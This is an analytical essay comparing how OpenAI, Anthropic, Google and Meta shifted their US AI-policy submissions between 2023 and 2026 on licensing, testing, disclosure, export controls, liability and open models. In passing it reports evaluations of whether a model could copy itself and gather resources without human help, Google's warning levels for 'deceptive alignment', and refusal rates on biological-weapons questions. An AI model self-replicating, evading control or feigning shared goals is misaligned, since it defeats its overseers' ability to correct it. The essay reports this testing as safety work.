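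The legal case for fair use does not depend on China. Sag, a copyright scholar, considers a Justice Department argument for fair use essentially the same as the one that won earlier cases on search engines and plagiarism detection. In those cases, software had to copy works but did not ordinarily pass their original expression on to the public.

### Risk and testing in the March submission

Most of the dangers OpenAI described in March 2025 came from Chinese AI or foreign spies. It warned that the Chinese Communist Party could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models, and that DeepSeek had to hand over user data on demand. It also said DeepSeek's models were more willing to give instructions for identity fraud and intellectual property theft. OpenAI asked the US government to coordinate international bans on Chinese AI infrastructure. For data centres in allied countries, it suggested a ban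 on Chinese equipment and models that threaten privacy or security.

OpenAI asked for precautions with American models too, mainly to prevent theft. It suggested that operators of data centres abroad could be required to meet standards for cybersecurity, staff vetting and the protection of model weights, and it wanted allied governments to coordinate these requirements. It was less enthusiastic about government controls on the weights themselves, which it said should strike a balance "if any" were necessary. In 2023 OpenAI had proposed strong security as a licence condition for models that might endanger the public, but in 2025 the stated purpose of security was to protect American intellectual property.

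Testing American models for severe dangers comes up only in the regulation strategy, where OpenAI proposed a voluntary arrangement overseen by the Commerce Department.

Other passages on testing are about government purchasing. OpenAI wanted a faster version of FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. To qualify, a company might need a recent penetration test, in which outside specialists try to break into its systems, and would have to address everything they found. This would be an outside check on developers, but only on those that wanted to sell to the government. The company's model might also have to rank in the top 20 on a recognised test such as MMLU, which measures broad knowledge and shows little about whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI also wanted agencies to be able to "test and experiment" with AI tools sooner, by which it meant trying them out.

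In its 2023 letter, OpenAI raised the possibility that a model might not share human values. In its March 2025 submission, it no longer discussed this possibility, and it used the word "aligned" to describe countries, infrastructure and university laboratories, but never a model's goals.

### October 2025: electricity, and some safety proposals

OpenAI's next submission, Lehane (2025), is a letter of 27 October to Michael Kratsios at OSTP, mostly about electricity. According to the letter, China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.) OpenAI called the difference an "electron gap" and urged OSTP to set a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year.

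To reach the target, OpenAI proposed tax credits for factories that make transformers and AI servers, a national reserve of copper and other materials, and faster environmental permits. Data centres would be able to connect to the grid sooner if they could reduce their power use when the grid was under strain. OpenAI also wanted federal money to train electricians and other skilled workers.

OpenAI supported these requests with an internal estimate that the first $1 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure could add more than 5 per cent to economic growth over three years. It does not explain in the letter how it reached this figure, and it had a large stake in the policy. Its Stargate data-centre programme already had six announced sites with nearly seven gigawatts of planned capacity. The proposed target is roughly double what the United States built in 2024 but less than a quarter of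 what China built, so meeting it wouldn't close the gap.

However, OpenAI still used the word "safety" more than ten times in October, mostly in a section on national security, up from three times in March. It wanted the export-control offices of the Commerce and State departments to exempt safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from lengthy licensing. Export law can require a licence even for sharing sensitive technical information with a foreign employee in the United States, which can delay tests by vetted staff. OpenAI also asked the Justice Department to give companies immunity for legitimate child-safety tests carried out under strict controls.

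OpenAI's other main safety proposal was to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute. It asked for more expert staff, regular comparisons of foreign AI systems, and an annual report on CAISI's evaluations and red-teaming. Companies would still choose whether to take part, and as an incentive, those that did would be protected from liability and from some state laws. These proposals could make safety testing easier and better, but none would require developers to do it.

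If the government did introduce new AI regulations, OpenAI wanted "accredited conformity assessment", in which an approved body checks a product against a recognised standard. This partly answers the questions it had left open in 2023 about who should assess models and by what standard. OpenAI also wanted rules to expire unless the government renewed them.

Copyright does not appear in the October letter, although in March OpenAI had said that the AI race depended on it.

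### OpenAI's explanations

On the day of the March submission, Lehane told Axios (2025) that the global conversation about AI had changed as people learned more about the technology. "Maybe the biggest risk here is actually missing out on the opportunity," he said.

Altman gave a different reason at the Senate hearing in May. Cruz asked what would happen if the United States adopted a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI, and Altman replied that it would be "disastrous". The question was about government approval, which includes the kind of licence OpenAI had supported in 2023. Lima-Strong, however, wrote in introducing the transcript that Altman was rejecting proposals that developers vet their own systems before release. Altman complained that European rules delayed new products by months. When Schatz asked whether the industry could regulate itself, Altman said no, but added that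 "as I've learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid of policy going too far.

He said more about this in June, in a live interview with the New York Times podcast Hard Fork. He still thought some regulation was necessary and wanted an adaptable framework for the riskiest capabilities, but he had become something like jaded about whether policymakers could keep up with the technology. He said a detailed law that took three years to write would be out of date, and different rules in each state would be a mess.

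This is a reasonable objection to a slow and detailed law, but a less convincing reason to abandon licensing, since a licensing agency could update its requirements without a new law. OpenAI also didn't propose the framework that Altman described. Its March submission included no binding rule for the riskiest capabilities, and in October it only advised the government on how to design any future regulations.

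Outside observers have offered other explanations. The analyst Peter Wildeford, whose comments appear in Zvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and trying to fit in with the new political mood. Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* describes how OpenAI's policy leadership passed from Anna Makanju, a former Obama administration official, to Lehane. Makanju signed the 2024 submission to NIST, and both 2025 submissions came from Lehane.

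The new leadership and the new president may explain why OpenAI emphasized freedom and China in 2025, but not why it had already left licensing out of its March 2024 submission. Altman's growing distrust of regulation could explain that omission, but he did not describe this distrust until 2025 and did not say when it began.

### What became of the 2023 proposals

The table compares OpenAI's 2023 proposals with its two 2025 submissions. "Absent" means neither submission mentions the proposal, and "reversed" means the company has since argued against it.

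| Proposal or position in June 2023 | Position in 2025 | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Licences to create the most capable models | In neither submission; Altman called prior government approval "disastrous" | Reversed |
| Registration of large training runs | None | Absent |
| Licences for computing providers | None | Absent |
| Risk assessment before release, as a licence condition | Government testing for companies that volunteer | Made voluntary |
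| State-of-the-art security, as a licence condition | Security standards for data centres abroad, to protect American technology | Kept in part |
| Safeguards on deployed models, as a licence condition | None | Absent |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Fewer legal obstacles to testing and a stronger CAISI | Kept, still voluntary |
| Independent assessments, with the details undecided | Accredited assessors if the government introduces new rules | Kept, conditionally |
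| Public system cards on risks and safeguards | None | Absent |
| Voluntary commitments on testing and on labelling AI content | Testing only | Kept in part |
| Consistent standards, including NIST's risk framework | Guidance on how NIST's framework relates to existing laws | Kept |

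## Anthropic: what stayed and what went

Anthropic kept warning the government about severe dangers from AI after OpenAI had almost stopped, but its proposals for who should deal with them changed. In June 2023 it proposed legal duties for AI developers. In March 2025 it mainly wanted federal agencies to test models and keep advanced chips out of China. By July 2025, when the White House published the Action Plan, it was again asking for an unconditional duty on developers.

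### June 2023: duties in stages

Anthropic told NTIA that nobody yet had a thorough process for evaluating advanced AI. It said precise tests did not yet exist for everything policymakers cared about, although many people outside the AI companies assumed they did. It therefore proposed some duties that could start soon and others that would have to wait for better tests.

A disclosure requirement could start soon. It would make companies that deploy AI systems reveal how they evaluated them and what they found, but would let them keep trade secrets and confidential details from the public. In the longer term, an agency such as NIST would write evaluation standards that companies would have to follow.

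Before starting a large training run, developers would also register it confidentially with their own national government. An entry could cover the model's size and type, the computing power, a safety plan, procedures for halting the run, and the people responsible. Anthropic suggested a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetical steps of a training run), which it defended only as a stopgap. Elsewhere in the letter, it argued that rules should depend on what a model can do, because limits based on computing power soon go out of date.

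Anthropic's strictest proposal was to halt the deployment of dangerous models. Researchers would work out a risk threshold, and the government would require developers to evaluate every model against it. A developer could release a model that fell below the threshold after confirming that it met existing safety standards. If a model exceeded the threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, deployment would halt until regulators had reviewed the model. Anthropic did not say where the threshold should lie or which agency would enforce the halt.

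Anthropic also wanted to require outside red-teaming before advanced systems were released. NIST could run the tests centrally, or independent researchers could test the models remotely. The requirement would take effect only once good outside testers were available, since almost everyone with the necessary skill worked at an AI company.

Auditors faced the same shortage, as Anthropic knew from experience. Since November 2022 it had worked with the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to test whether its model could "survive and spread", meaning copy itself and acquire resources without human help. ARC's testers still relied heavily on Anthropic's staff to draw out what the model could do, which took up staff time and created a conflict of interest.

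Auditors' access to models was another difficulty. Auditors with only an ordinary customer's access can miss abilities that appear after further training, but giving them the weights risks a leak. Anthropic was building an interface that would let ARC retrain the model without seeing its weights. It also suggested that auditors and companies temporarily exchange staff.

Two of Anthropic's proposals would have placed no requirements on developers. The first was public grants for interpretability research. Anthropic advised against requiring models to be interpretable, because no developer could yet comply. The second was guidance on antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that AI companies would know how far they could cooperate on safety.

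The body of the letter goes further than its opening summary. Anthropic proposed mandatory standards for secure software development at frontier developers, protection for whistleblowers, and possibly liability for companies that failed to evaluate their systems and disclose the risks. It also said the government could explore a registry of advanced AI chips, inspections of developers, and tracking of exported model weights, which would let officials verify that developers were meeting safety standards.

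Anthropic opposed making developers solely liable for every harm, since they cannot predict all the uses of a general-purpose model, and it warned that competing certifications in different countries would obstruct trade. It also said audits should catch threats without weakening American competitiveness, so competitiveness was already a concern for the company in 2023.

### March 2025: a list of tasks for the government

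Anthropic based its Action Plan submission of 6 March 2025 on a forecast about "powerful AI". It used the term for systems that could match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as an office worker does, work alone for hours, days or even weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots. Anthropic thought such systems could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a summary on its website, it gave a narrower window of late 2026 or early 2027. In the submission, Anthropic hedged the date but stated flatly that someone would build powerful AI during Trump's presidency.

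Anthropic's first recommendation was that the government should be able to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic, for national security risks. It asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build on the institute's voluntary testing agreements with companies. NIST would develop evaluations with the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security. The government would also need classified computing facilities for the tests and a team that understood both AI and national security.

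The 2025 submission contains one sentence on requiring developers to test, and it makes that duty conditional on evidence of critical national security risks. Carvão and colleagues cited the sentence as a call for mandatory evaluations but left out its second half, which says the government must first be able to produce and weigh that evidence. The full sentence supports only a possible future duty. They also wrote that Anthropic argued for red-teaming of high-risk models. Anthropic did so in 2023, but its 2025 submission doesn't mention red-teaming.

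Anthropic did not say how much evidence would justify the duty or who would decide. By its own account, some evidence already existed, because it had confirmed its worrying results on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and biological weapons in voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes.

Anthropic's most detailed requests were about export controls. It wanted to stop sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had introduced for that market in 2024. The H20 is weaker than Nvidia's H100 for the initial training of a model but very good at generating text. Text generation matters because developers increasingly improve models by having them generate many answers and rewarding the good ones.

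Anthropic also worried about smuggling through other countries. Under Biden's diffusion rule, buyers in the middle tier of countries could order up to about 1,700 H100s, worth roughly $40 million, without a review. Anthropic wanted a lower limit. It also proposed that countries with a high risk of smuggling be required to sign an agreement with the United States before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. These countries would have to align their export controls with American ones and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* noted that Microsoft and Nvidia took a different view of chip controls.

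Anthropic also wanted better security at AI laboratories, because stealing a finished model would give a thief the product of chips that export controls had kept out of reach. It proposed classified channels between laboratories and intelligence agencies, faster security clearances, and new NIST standards for the computer clusters that train and run models. Federal purchasing rules would give companies a reason to adopt stronger security. The submission comes closest to addressing the loss of human control when it asks for a government study of how to ensure "sufficient control" over highly agentic models, which act with little supervision.

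Anthropic proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027. *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy* (Covarrubias 2025) put that at about 4 per cent of US grid capacity. It is about as much as the whole country added in 2024, according to figures OpenAI later gave OSTP. Anthropic expected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027. It argued that without enough power at home, developers might move to authoritarian countries with cheap energy, where a foreign government could steal or seize their models.

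The last two recommendations were about using AI in government and measuring AI's effects. Anthropic wanted the government to identify every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI wherever appropriate. It also wanted the Census Bureau to ask people and businesses more about their use of AI, and wanted federal agencies to examine how AI might change the tax base.

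Anthropic returned to disclosure in its conclusion, saying it was essential for the administration to "encourage" companies to share more about how they develop, test and secure their models. In 2023 it had wanted the government to require companies to disclose their evaluations.

### DeepSeek's R1 and the biological weapons questions

To show why the government needed its own tests, Anthropic used R1, a model that DeepSeek had released for anyone to download in January 2025. Anthropic told OSTP that R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, but did not say how many it had asked. It also said that R1 lacked capabilities that directly threatened national security, so its concern was what a stronger model with equally weak safeguards might do.

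Six months later, Anthropic gave figures for a newer version, R1-0528, which DeepSeek released in May. The figures appear in *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), in which Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy answered written questions from a House committee on China. Anthropic asked the model 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons that specialists had rated as "concerning". R1-0528 refused four, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

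DeepSeek's model was therefore much more willing to answer, but the Claude models also failed to refuse 11 or 12 of the questions. Clark's figures don't support Representative Haley Stevens's statement, in her question to him, that American models like Claude "consistently refuse" such requests. The test was also small, and Anthropic was assessing a competitor. Clark reported how often each model refused, not whether the answers would have helped anyone make a weapon.

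The R1 example is a good argument for government testing of foreign models, because US law can't easily make a Chinese developer test its own. Officials could have learned from a test what R1 would do, but they could not have recalled the model once people had downloaded it. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet result is better evidence for requiring American developers to test their models, since Anthropic found the danger in its own product and a US law could require other companies to look for it.

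### After March: chips, transparency and a permanent testing centre

Anthropic's next federal submission, in April, was about chips. The company told the Commerce Department, which had issued the diffusion rule, that the rule gave the United States a chance to extend its lead in AI. It wanted any changes to make the rule better at limiting China's access to advanced chips, and it suggested measures against smuggling. Anthropic published a summary, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), on 30 April. Eight days later, Senator Cruz said that Trump planned to rescind the rule.

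The White House released the Action Plan in July, and Anthropic responded the same day. It welcomed the sections on energy and government adoption, which were close to its own proposals, and the plan's support for CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute. It also praised the plan for supporting research on interpretability and keeping AI systems under control. Anthropic had made interpretability one of its main themes in 2023 but did not include it in its March requests.

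Anthropic had two main complaints. The administration had recently decided to allow H20 sales to China, and Anthropic wanted it to keep the controls. Anthropic also said the plan did too little on transparency. It wanted leading developers to have to report publicly on their safety tests and what their models can do. It said they should also meet basic standards for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and that outsiders should be able to check whether they do.

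These would be legal requirements, ideally in a single national standard. Anthropic opposed a ban on state AI laws if Congress did not act. It pointed out that it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had voluntary safety frameworks. It cited the stronger protections against weapons-related misuse that it had recently activated for its new model, Claude Opus 4, as proof that safety rules need not slow innovation. But a company's choice to protect one product is weak evidence of what a legal duty would cost its competitors.

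Anthropic asked for more in its July response than in its March submission, where it had asked the government only to encourage disclosure. It may have thought in March that a legal duty had little chance, or it may have developed the proposal in between, since it had already put forward its own transparency framework by the time the plan came out. Either way, the March submission alone understates the regulation Anthropic was prepared to support in 2025.

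In September, members of Congress gave Clark a chance to ask for stricter rules. Stevens asked whether Congress should consider guardrails or licences for open models that raise national security risks. He replied that the government should be able to test all frontier models, open or proprietary, and did not take up the idea of licences. He asked Congress to make CAISI permanent in law and give it more experts and classified computing facilities. He also spoke of "encouraging" developers to include guardrails and referred the committee to Anthropic's article on transparency. None of the questions was about transparency rules for American developers, so his answers are weak evidence that Anthropic had abandoned the duties it proposed in July.

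In the last consultation in the series, OSTP asked people which federal rules hinder AI. It published the notice on 26 September 2025 and accepted replies until 27 October (OSTP, 2025). Anthropic had praised the Action Plan for promising this consultation, but it is unclear whether the company replied.

### Which duties survived

The table compares the main 2023 proposals with Anthropic's two statements on the Action Plan. "None" means Anthropic made no comparable request or comment in that document.

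| Proposal in June 2023 | March 2025 | July 2025 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must disclose evaluation methods and results | Government should encourage disclosure | Leading developers must report publicly | Duty weakened, then restored |
| Developers must test models against a risk threshold | Required if there is evidence of critical national security risks | Leading developers must assess and manage catastrophic risks | Duty survived, conditionally in March |
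| Deployment halts if a model is too risky and its safeguards are inadequate | None | None | Disappeared |
| Developers must register large training runs | None | None | Disappeared |
| Outside red-teaming before release | Government testing, building on voluntary agreements | Continued investment in CAISI | Became a task for government |
| Independent auditors with deep access to models | Government experts and classified computing for tests | None | Became a task for government |
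| Mandatory secure software standards | NIST standards, with incentives through federal purchasing | None | Became a task for government |
| Tracking of advanced chips and exported weights | Tighter export controls | Keep controls on the H20 | Kept, for a different purpose |
| Public funding for interpretability | None | Praise for the plan's support | Disappeared, then returned |
| Antitrust guidance on safety cooperation | None | None | Disappeared |
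| Whistleblower protections | None | None | Disappeared |

Anthropic's position on testing changed less than it first appears. Its 2023 proposals for a risk threshold and mandatory red-teaming also depended on work that nobody had yet done. In both years it wanted the government to help develop tests before requiring developers to use them. The clearest retreat was on disclosure and registration, which did not need better tests. Registration had been federal policy under Biden's Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report training runs above the same 10^26 threshold. Trump revoked that order less than two months before Anthropic wrote to OSTP, and Anthropic did not ask him to restore the requirement.

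Anthropic's 2025 submission also dropped a request unrelated to safety. In 2023 the company had wanted clearer law on who owns AI-generated work, possibly with ownership going to the developer or the user, which would have been commercially useful. The 2025 submission was half as long and covered a different set of topics, so it was bound to omit some earlier requests. That plausibly explains the loss of antitrust guidance, a minor item, but it is a weaker explanation for the loss of the halt on dangerous models, which had been central to Anthropic's 2023 plan.

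Chip tracking is the clearest case of a proposal that survived with a new purpose. Anthropic proposed it in 2023 to check that developers, including American ones, were following safety rules, and in 2025 to keep China behind. The firmest rules Anthropic requested in March 2025 would therefore have applied to chip sellers and foreign governments, whereas the 2023 rules would have applied to Anthropic's own models. The 2025 rules would have placed little burden on Anthropic, since it doesn't sell chips, and would have held back its Chinese competitors.

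There is strong evidence that Anthropic remained concerned about frontier risk. It made government testing its first recommendation in March, reported a worrying result about its newest model, and in July criticised an otherwise welcome plan for doing too little about catastrophic risk. Anthropic also had sensible reasons for giving the government more of the testing. Clark told Congress that the company knows less about national security than federal agencies do, and that the country needs tests that people broadly accept as legitimate. An agency with classified information about weapons can judge some of a model's answers better than the model's developer can.

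The binding duties Anthropic proposed for developers still shrank, even counting the July 2025 proposals. Under the 2023 plan, a developer whose model was too dangerous would have had to stop deployment until regulators reviewed it. Under the July proposals, the developer would have to assess the danger, manage it to a basic standard and publish its findings. CAISI could also test the model, but only if the company agreed. Anthropic no longer asked for a regulator that could stop the release.

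## Google and Meta: liability and open models

Google and Meta had fewer safety proposals to withdraw than OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither Google nor Meta appears to have asked for licences or for registration of training runs, and in 2023 Google argued against creating a new AI regulator. In March 2025 Google wanted to limit developers' liability, and Meta wanted to keep the freedom to release open models. Both companies had taken earlier versions of these positions under Biden.

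### Google in 2023: no "Department of AI"

Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, filed a joint comment with NTIA in June 2023. They proposed a "hub-and-spoke" system, in which the agencies that already regulate banks, hospitals and other industries would oversee AI in their own fields, with advice from NIST. According to Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'*, Google thought this would work better than a new agency writing "upstream rules" that could not suit every use of a model. Google wanted existing regulators to use their current powers and explain how those powers applied to AI.

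This system suits harms within one industry. For example, a banking regulator can examine a model that approves loans. But no industry regulator is clearly responsible for a general-purpose model that could help someone make a weapon. NIST writes standards but doesn't enforce them, whereas the licensing agency OpenAI proposed would have regulated such models.

Google agreed that audits, assessments and certifications could give outsiders some assurance, according to Search Engine Journal, but said they were hard to carry out because so many things affect a system's risks. It suggested concentrating on the most likely ways AI could significantly affect society, which would favour common harms over rare disasters.

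*Lab Statements on AI Governance*, by Wei, Moulange and colleagues, compared the public positions of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2023. It cited Google's comment as evidence that the company supported, or might support, independent evaluation before release, regulation in proportion to risk, and system cards. It listed OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of licensing or registration but left Google's entry blank, which meant that a search lasting nine person-hours had found no statement either way. A longer search is unlikely to have found support for licensing, since Google objected to a new agency.

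None of these accounts quotes anything on catastrophic risk from Google's 33-page comment. The full comment is in NTIA's public docket, and one substantial passage on the subject would change this assessment. Google's researchers were writing about catastrophic risk elsewhere. In May 2023, weeks before NTIA's deadline, DeepMind staff and outside co-authors, including Anthropic's Jack Clark, published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They argued that developers needed dangerous-capability evaluations and "alignment evaluations", which test whether a model is inclined to use its abilities to cause harm.

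The paper's advice to governments went well beyond hub-and-spoke. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it recommended mandatory external audits of highly capable general-purpose systems and rules making clear that developers should not deploy models that pose extreme risks. A research paper does not commit its authors' employer, but this one shows that some of Google's experts favoured stricter oversight than the company is known to have requested from NTIA.

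### Google in March 2025: energy, exports and copyright

Google told OSTP that policymakers had given "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI and had often ignored the harm that badly designed regulation can do. It called a shortage of new electricity the main near-term obstacle to building AI infrastructure, citing a projection that AI data centres worldwide would need nearly 40 gigawatts more power in 2026 than in 2024. It wanted faster permits, more transmission lines, closer links between regional grids, and public support to make investing in new power technology less risky.

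Google asked for "balanced" export controls. It said Biden's diffusion rule placed "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", of which Google is one. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) found that the developers disagreed about this rule more than their shared complaints suggested. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to adjust it, while Google disliked the whole rule. But Google supported more resources for the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls, including AI tools to catch smugglers.

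Google made a copyright request similar to OpenAI's but argued for it more mildly. It asked the government to preserve fair use and exceptions for "text-and-data mining", which allow software to copy works to analyse them. Google said these rules spared developers long, unpredictable negotiations without significantly affecting rightsholders. It also wanted privacy law to exempt publicly available information so that developers could train on it.

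Google named China only in a paragraph on patents. It warned that foreign companies could use patents granted by mistake to obstruct American firms, and noted that China's US patent grants had grown by more than 30 per cent in a year. It asked the Patent and Trademark Office to keep a procedure that lets companies challenge such patents. Google also wrote about a "global AI competition", but its arguments relied far less on China than OpenAI's did.

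Three paragraphs near the end of the filing cover frontier model testing. By a rough word count, they make up 7 or 8 per cent of the text, about twice OpenAI's share on the subject and less than Anthropic's. Google wanted the government to be able to test frontier models for CBRN and cybersecurity dangers, where officials have expertise that companies lack. It suggested that the Commerce Department and NIST create voluntary evaluations, help a private evaluation industry develop, and write guidelines for "responsible scaling", meaning precautions that increase with a model's abilities.

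Google also proposed "home government" testing. A developer would work with its own government on a narrow set of security tests, and other countries would accept the results. This could lead to better tests, because governments would not have to repeat each other's work. It would also help Google sell its models abroad without a separate examination in each country.

Google described model cards, short documents on a model's design and performance, as an industry norm that governments should encourage. But it opposed compulsory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets or show attackers how to get around a model's protections. Google had also supported documents like model cards in 2023, so its position on disclosure seems to have changed little.

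### Who should answer for misuse?

A developer trains a model, a deployer builds it into a product or service, and an end user gives it instructions. Google proposed that whoever has the most control over a step should be responsible for it and bear any liability. Under this proposal, the deployer would manage the risks, monitor the product and keep records, since developers often cannot see how a deployer uses their model. The developer would supply the documentation the deployer needed to follow the law.

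This is reasonable for many everyday harms. If a hospital uses a general-purpose model for diagnosis without checking its accuracy on patients, the hospital is much better placed than the developer to prevent mistakes. But Google added that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users", with no exception for severe or predictable misuse.

Google had taken a narrower position in March 2024, when it told NTIA that developers should not bear *sole* responsibility for the risks of open models. A developer could still share the blame with a criminal who misused its model under that principle, but not under Google's 2025 wording.

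Platformer illustrated the problem with the example of someone using a future version of Gemini, Google's main family of models, to create a new pathogen. That person could go to prison but could never compensate the victims of an epidemic. There might also be no separate deployer to hold responsible. Google runs the Gemini app itself, so it is both developer and deployer there. It also publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models, as its *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) explains, and an attacker can run those without going through any company. In either case, nobody able to pay for the damage would be liable for it.

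The developer has the most control over training a model, testing it for dangerous abilities and teaching it to refuse harmful requests. Google's own principle of control suggests that the developer should bear some responsibility if a disaster happened because it had neglected those steps. Google could hardly claim that such misuse was unforeseeable, because it asked the government in the same filing to test models for CBRN dangers.

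Making developers liable for every crime committed with their models would punish careful companies as well as careless ones, and might discourage them from releasing useful general-purpose models. A law could avoid this by making developers liable only if they failed to take reasonable precautions. Google did not discuss that option, but it did not ask Congress for immunity from lawsuits either. The passage is in its section on international policy, where Google was partly concerned with foreign laws on high-risk AI.

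The testing Google proposed was voluntary. Without compulsory tests, the threat of a lawsuit is one of the few legal reasons a developer would have to look for dangerous abilities before release. Google's proposals would have weakened that incentive without creating a legal duty to test.

### What changed at Google

In 2023 Google suggested independent assessment of high-risk AI for companies that deploy it, but in 2025 it left those companies to manage the risks themselves. This is the clearest loss between its two submissions. Google still supported NIST, industry regulators and published model documentation in 2025. It is not known to have ever asked for licences, registration or a dedicated regulator, so their absence in 2025 is not a retreat. Its proposals on CBRN testing may be new, since nothing similar appears in the accounts of the 2023 comment.

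Google was more explicit about severe dangers outside the US consultations. In an undated report to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Google described an internal framework with two sets of warning levels, one for severe misuse and one for "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing different ones. The OSTP submission mentions progress towards AGI but not deceptive alignment, although the OECD report cites Google documents published the month before that submission.

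Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published 15 months after the Action Plan filing, contains much stronger proposals. It proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation, funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency. The organisation would be modelled partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for American stockbrokers. It would check developers' safety practices before they released frontier models in the United States. A threshold of 10^26 training operations could determine which developers had to join, until experts agreed on a standard based on what models can do.

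Each developer would have to publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, safeguards and plans for serious incidents. At first, annual audits would check only whether the developer had followed its own framework. Once the organisation had adopted technical standards, auditors could examine the models as well. Audit reports would stay confidential. The organisation would be less independent than a government regulator because industry representatives would sit on its board.

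Even so, this is a major change from 2023, when Google objected to a new agency with upstream rules, and from March 2025, when it said governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on model development. Google cited recent advances in models' cybersecurity and biology capabilities and a new executive order on advanced AI, so it may have been responding to the government as well as to the technology. In the 2026 paper, Google still does not say whether developers should be held responsible for misuse, only that AI raises new questions about how to "determine intent and assign responsibility" under existing law.

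### Meta in 2024: catastrophic misuse and open weights

It is unclear whether Meta answered NTIA's 2023 consultation. The best earlier text for comparison is Meta's March 2024 submission to NTIA's consultation on open model weights. Axios (2024) described that consultation as a chance for Meta and Google to be heard in a debate that Microsoft and OpenAI had dominated.

The comparison for Meta is weaker than those for the other developers because NTIA had asked about the benefits and risks of publishing weights, which Meta did with Llama, its main family of models. Meta was bound to defend open models in its reply. A submission to the 2023 consultation on audits would have been a better guide to its views on oversight.

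Meta (2024) devoted about nine of its 48 pages to evaluations. More than 350 people had helped red-team Llama 2, and Meta had tested specifically whether the model could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. For future models, it had hired outside specialists, with an emphasis on chemical and biological risks. The submission included no results from the weapons tests, whereas OpenAI had told NIST the month before how its biological experiment worked and what it had found.

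Catastrophic misuse was a small part of this discussion. Weapons of mass destruction were one of 13 kinds of harm for which Meta said the industry needed common evaluations, alongside others such as child sexual exploitation and defamation. When NTIA asked how hostile governments or other groups might use open weights to create security risks, Meta replied that they would use any technology they could get, including closed models.

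Meta relied mainly on "marginal risk analysis", which compares the danger from an open model with the danger that already exists from older technology and closed models. Using phishing as its example, Meta argued that criminals could already write fraudulent emails without AI and that a language model causes no harm until somebody acts on the message, so protecting recipients better would do more good than restricting models. It did not work through a similar example for biological weapons, where even a few successful attacks could do enormous damage.

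NTIA also asked which risks of open weights were the most severe. Meta answered that "the most severe risk" would be the United States restricting open models while other countries kept developing them.

But elsewhere Meta conceded that a determined and well-funded opponent could overcome any technical method it knew of for regaining control of published weights. It also accepted that a skilled developer could remove a model's safeguards. Meta concluded that it had to assess models carefully before release, and said it did not think every model should be open. It had restricted access to Audiobox, an audio model, because people might use it to imitate voices.

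But Meta wanted to make these decisions itself. It called it "premature" to require particular tests before experts agreed on how to measure the risks, and it opposed new binding laws for now. It rejected the 10^26 threshold in Biden's executive order, arguing that smaller models could become just as dangerous after further training. It did ask the government to fund the AI Safety Institute properly and speed up its work, and it supported federal legislation based on common standards.

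### Open models and the race with China

Meta's argument about foreign competition also predates the Trump administration. In 2024 it told NTIA that developers around the world would build on whichever open models were available, and that if the United States restricted its own, other countries would supply replacements that might not reflect American values. Meta pointed to models from the Chinese companies Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba. It also noted that the government had once restricted exports of encryption software and later reversed many of the limits.

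A year later, Meta made the same case in terms of a race against China. It told OSTP that open models were essential to winning, according to Platformer, which received a copy of the submission from Meta. Meta argued that export controls on these models would "take the U.S. out of that race" and let companies such as DeepSeek set the standard for the rest of the world. It also asked Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use. Meta had not publicised its filing when Meyer compared the companies' proposals.

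Part of this argument is convincing. If a Chinese model of similar ability is already free to download, keeping an American one off the internet does little to prevent misuse and may reduce American companies' influence. Other companies also opposed controls. Axios reported that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, called export controls on open models heavy-handed, and that IBM wanted the government to restrict exports of hardware instead of weights. Both companies have an interest in open models, though.

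The argument is weaker for a model more capable than any already available, because publishing it would give everyone, including people in China, a new ability. Platformer noted that Meta's submission did not mention that researchers had already used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. DeepSeek's success is also awkward evidence for Meta, because Meta's freedom to publish Llama had not stopped a Chinese competitor from releasing a popular open model.

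Meta's warning about export controls also omits a narrower rule, under which the government could restrict only the open models that failed a test for dangerous abilities. Meta's 2024 submission offered some basis for such a rule, since it called for standard thresholds and accepted that some models should stay closed. But Meta wanted those standards to guide companies' own decisions.

The White House largely sided with Meta on open models. Semafor described the July 2025 Action Plan as taking a "more the merrier" approach to AI development on American terms, with measures to encourage open models. Meta had already campaigned for open models under Biden, whose officials seemed less receptive, so it is unclear from the filing how much Meta influenced the change.

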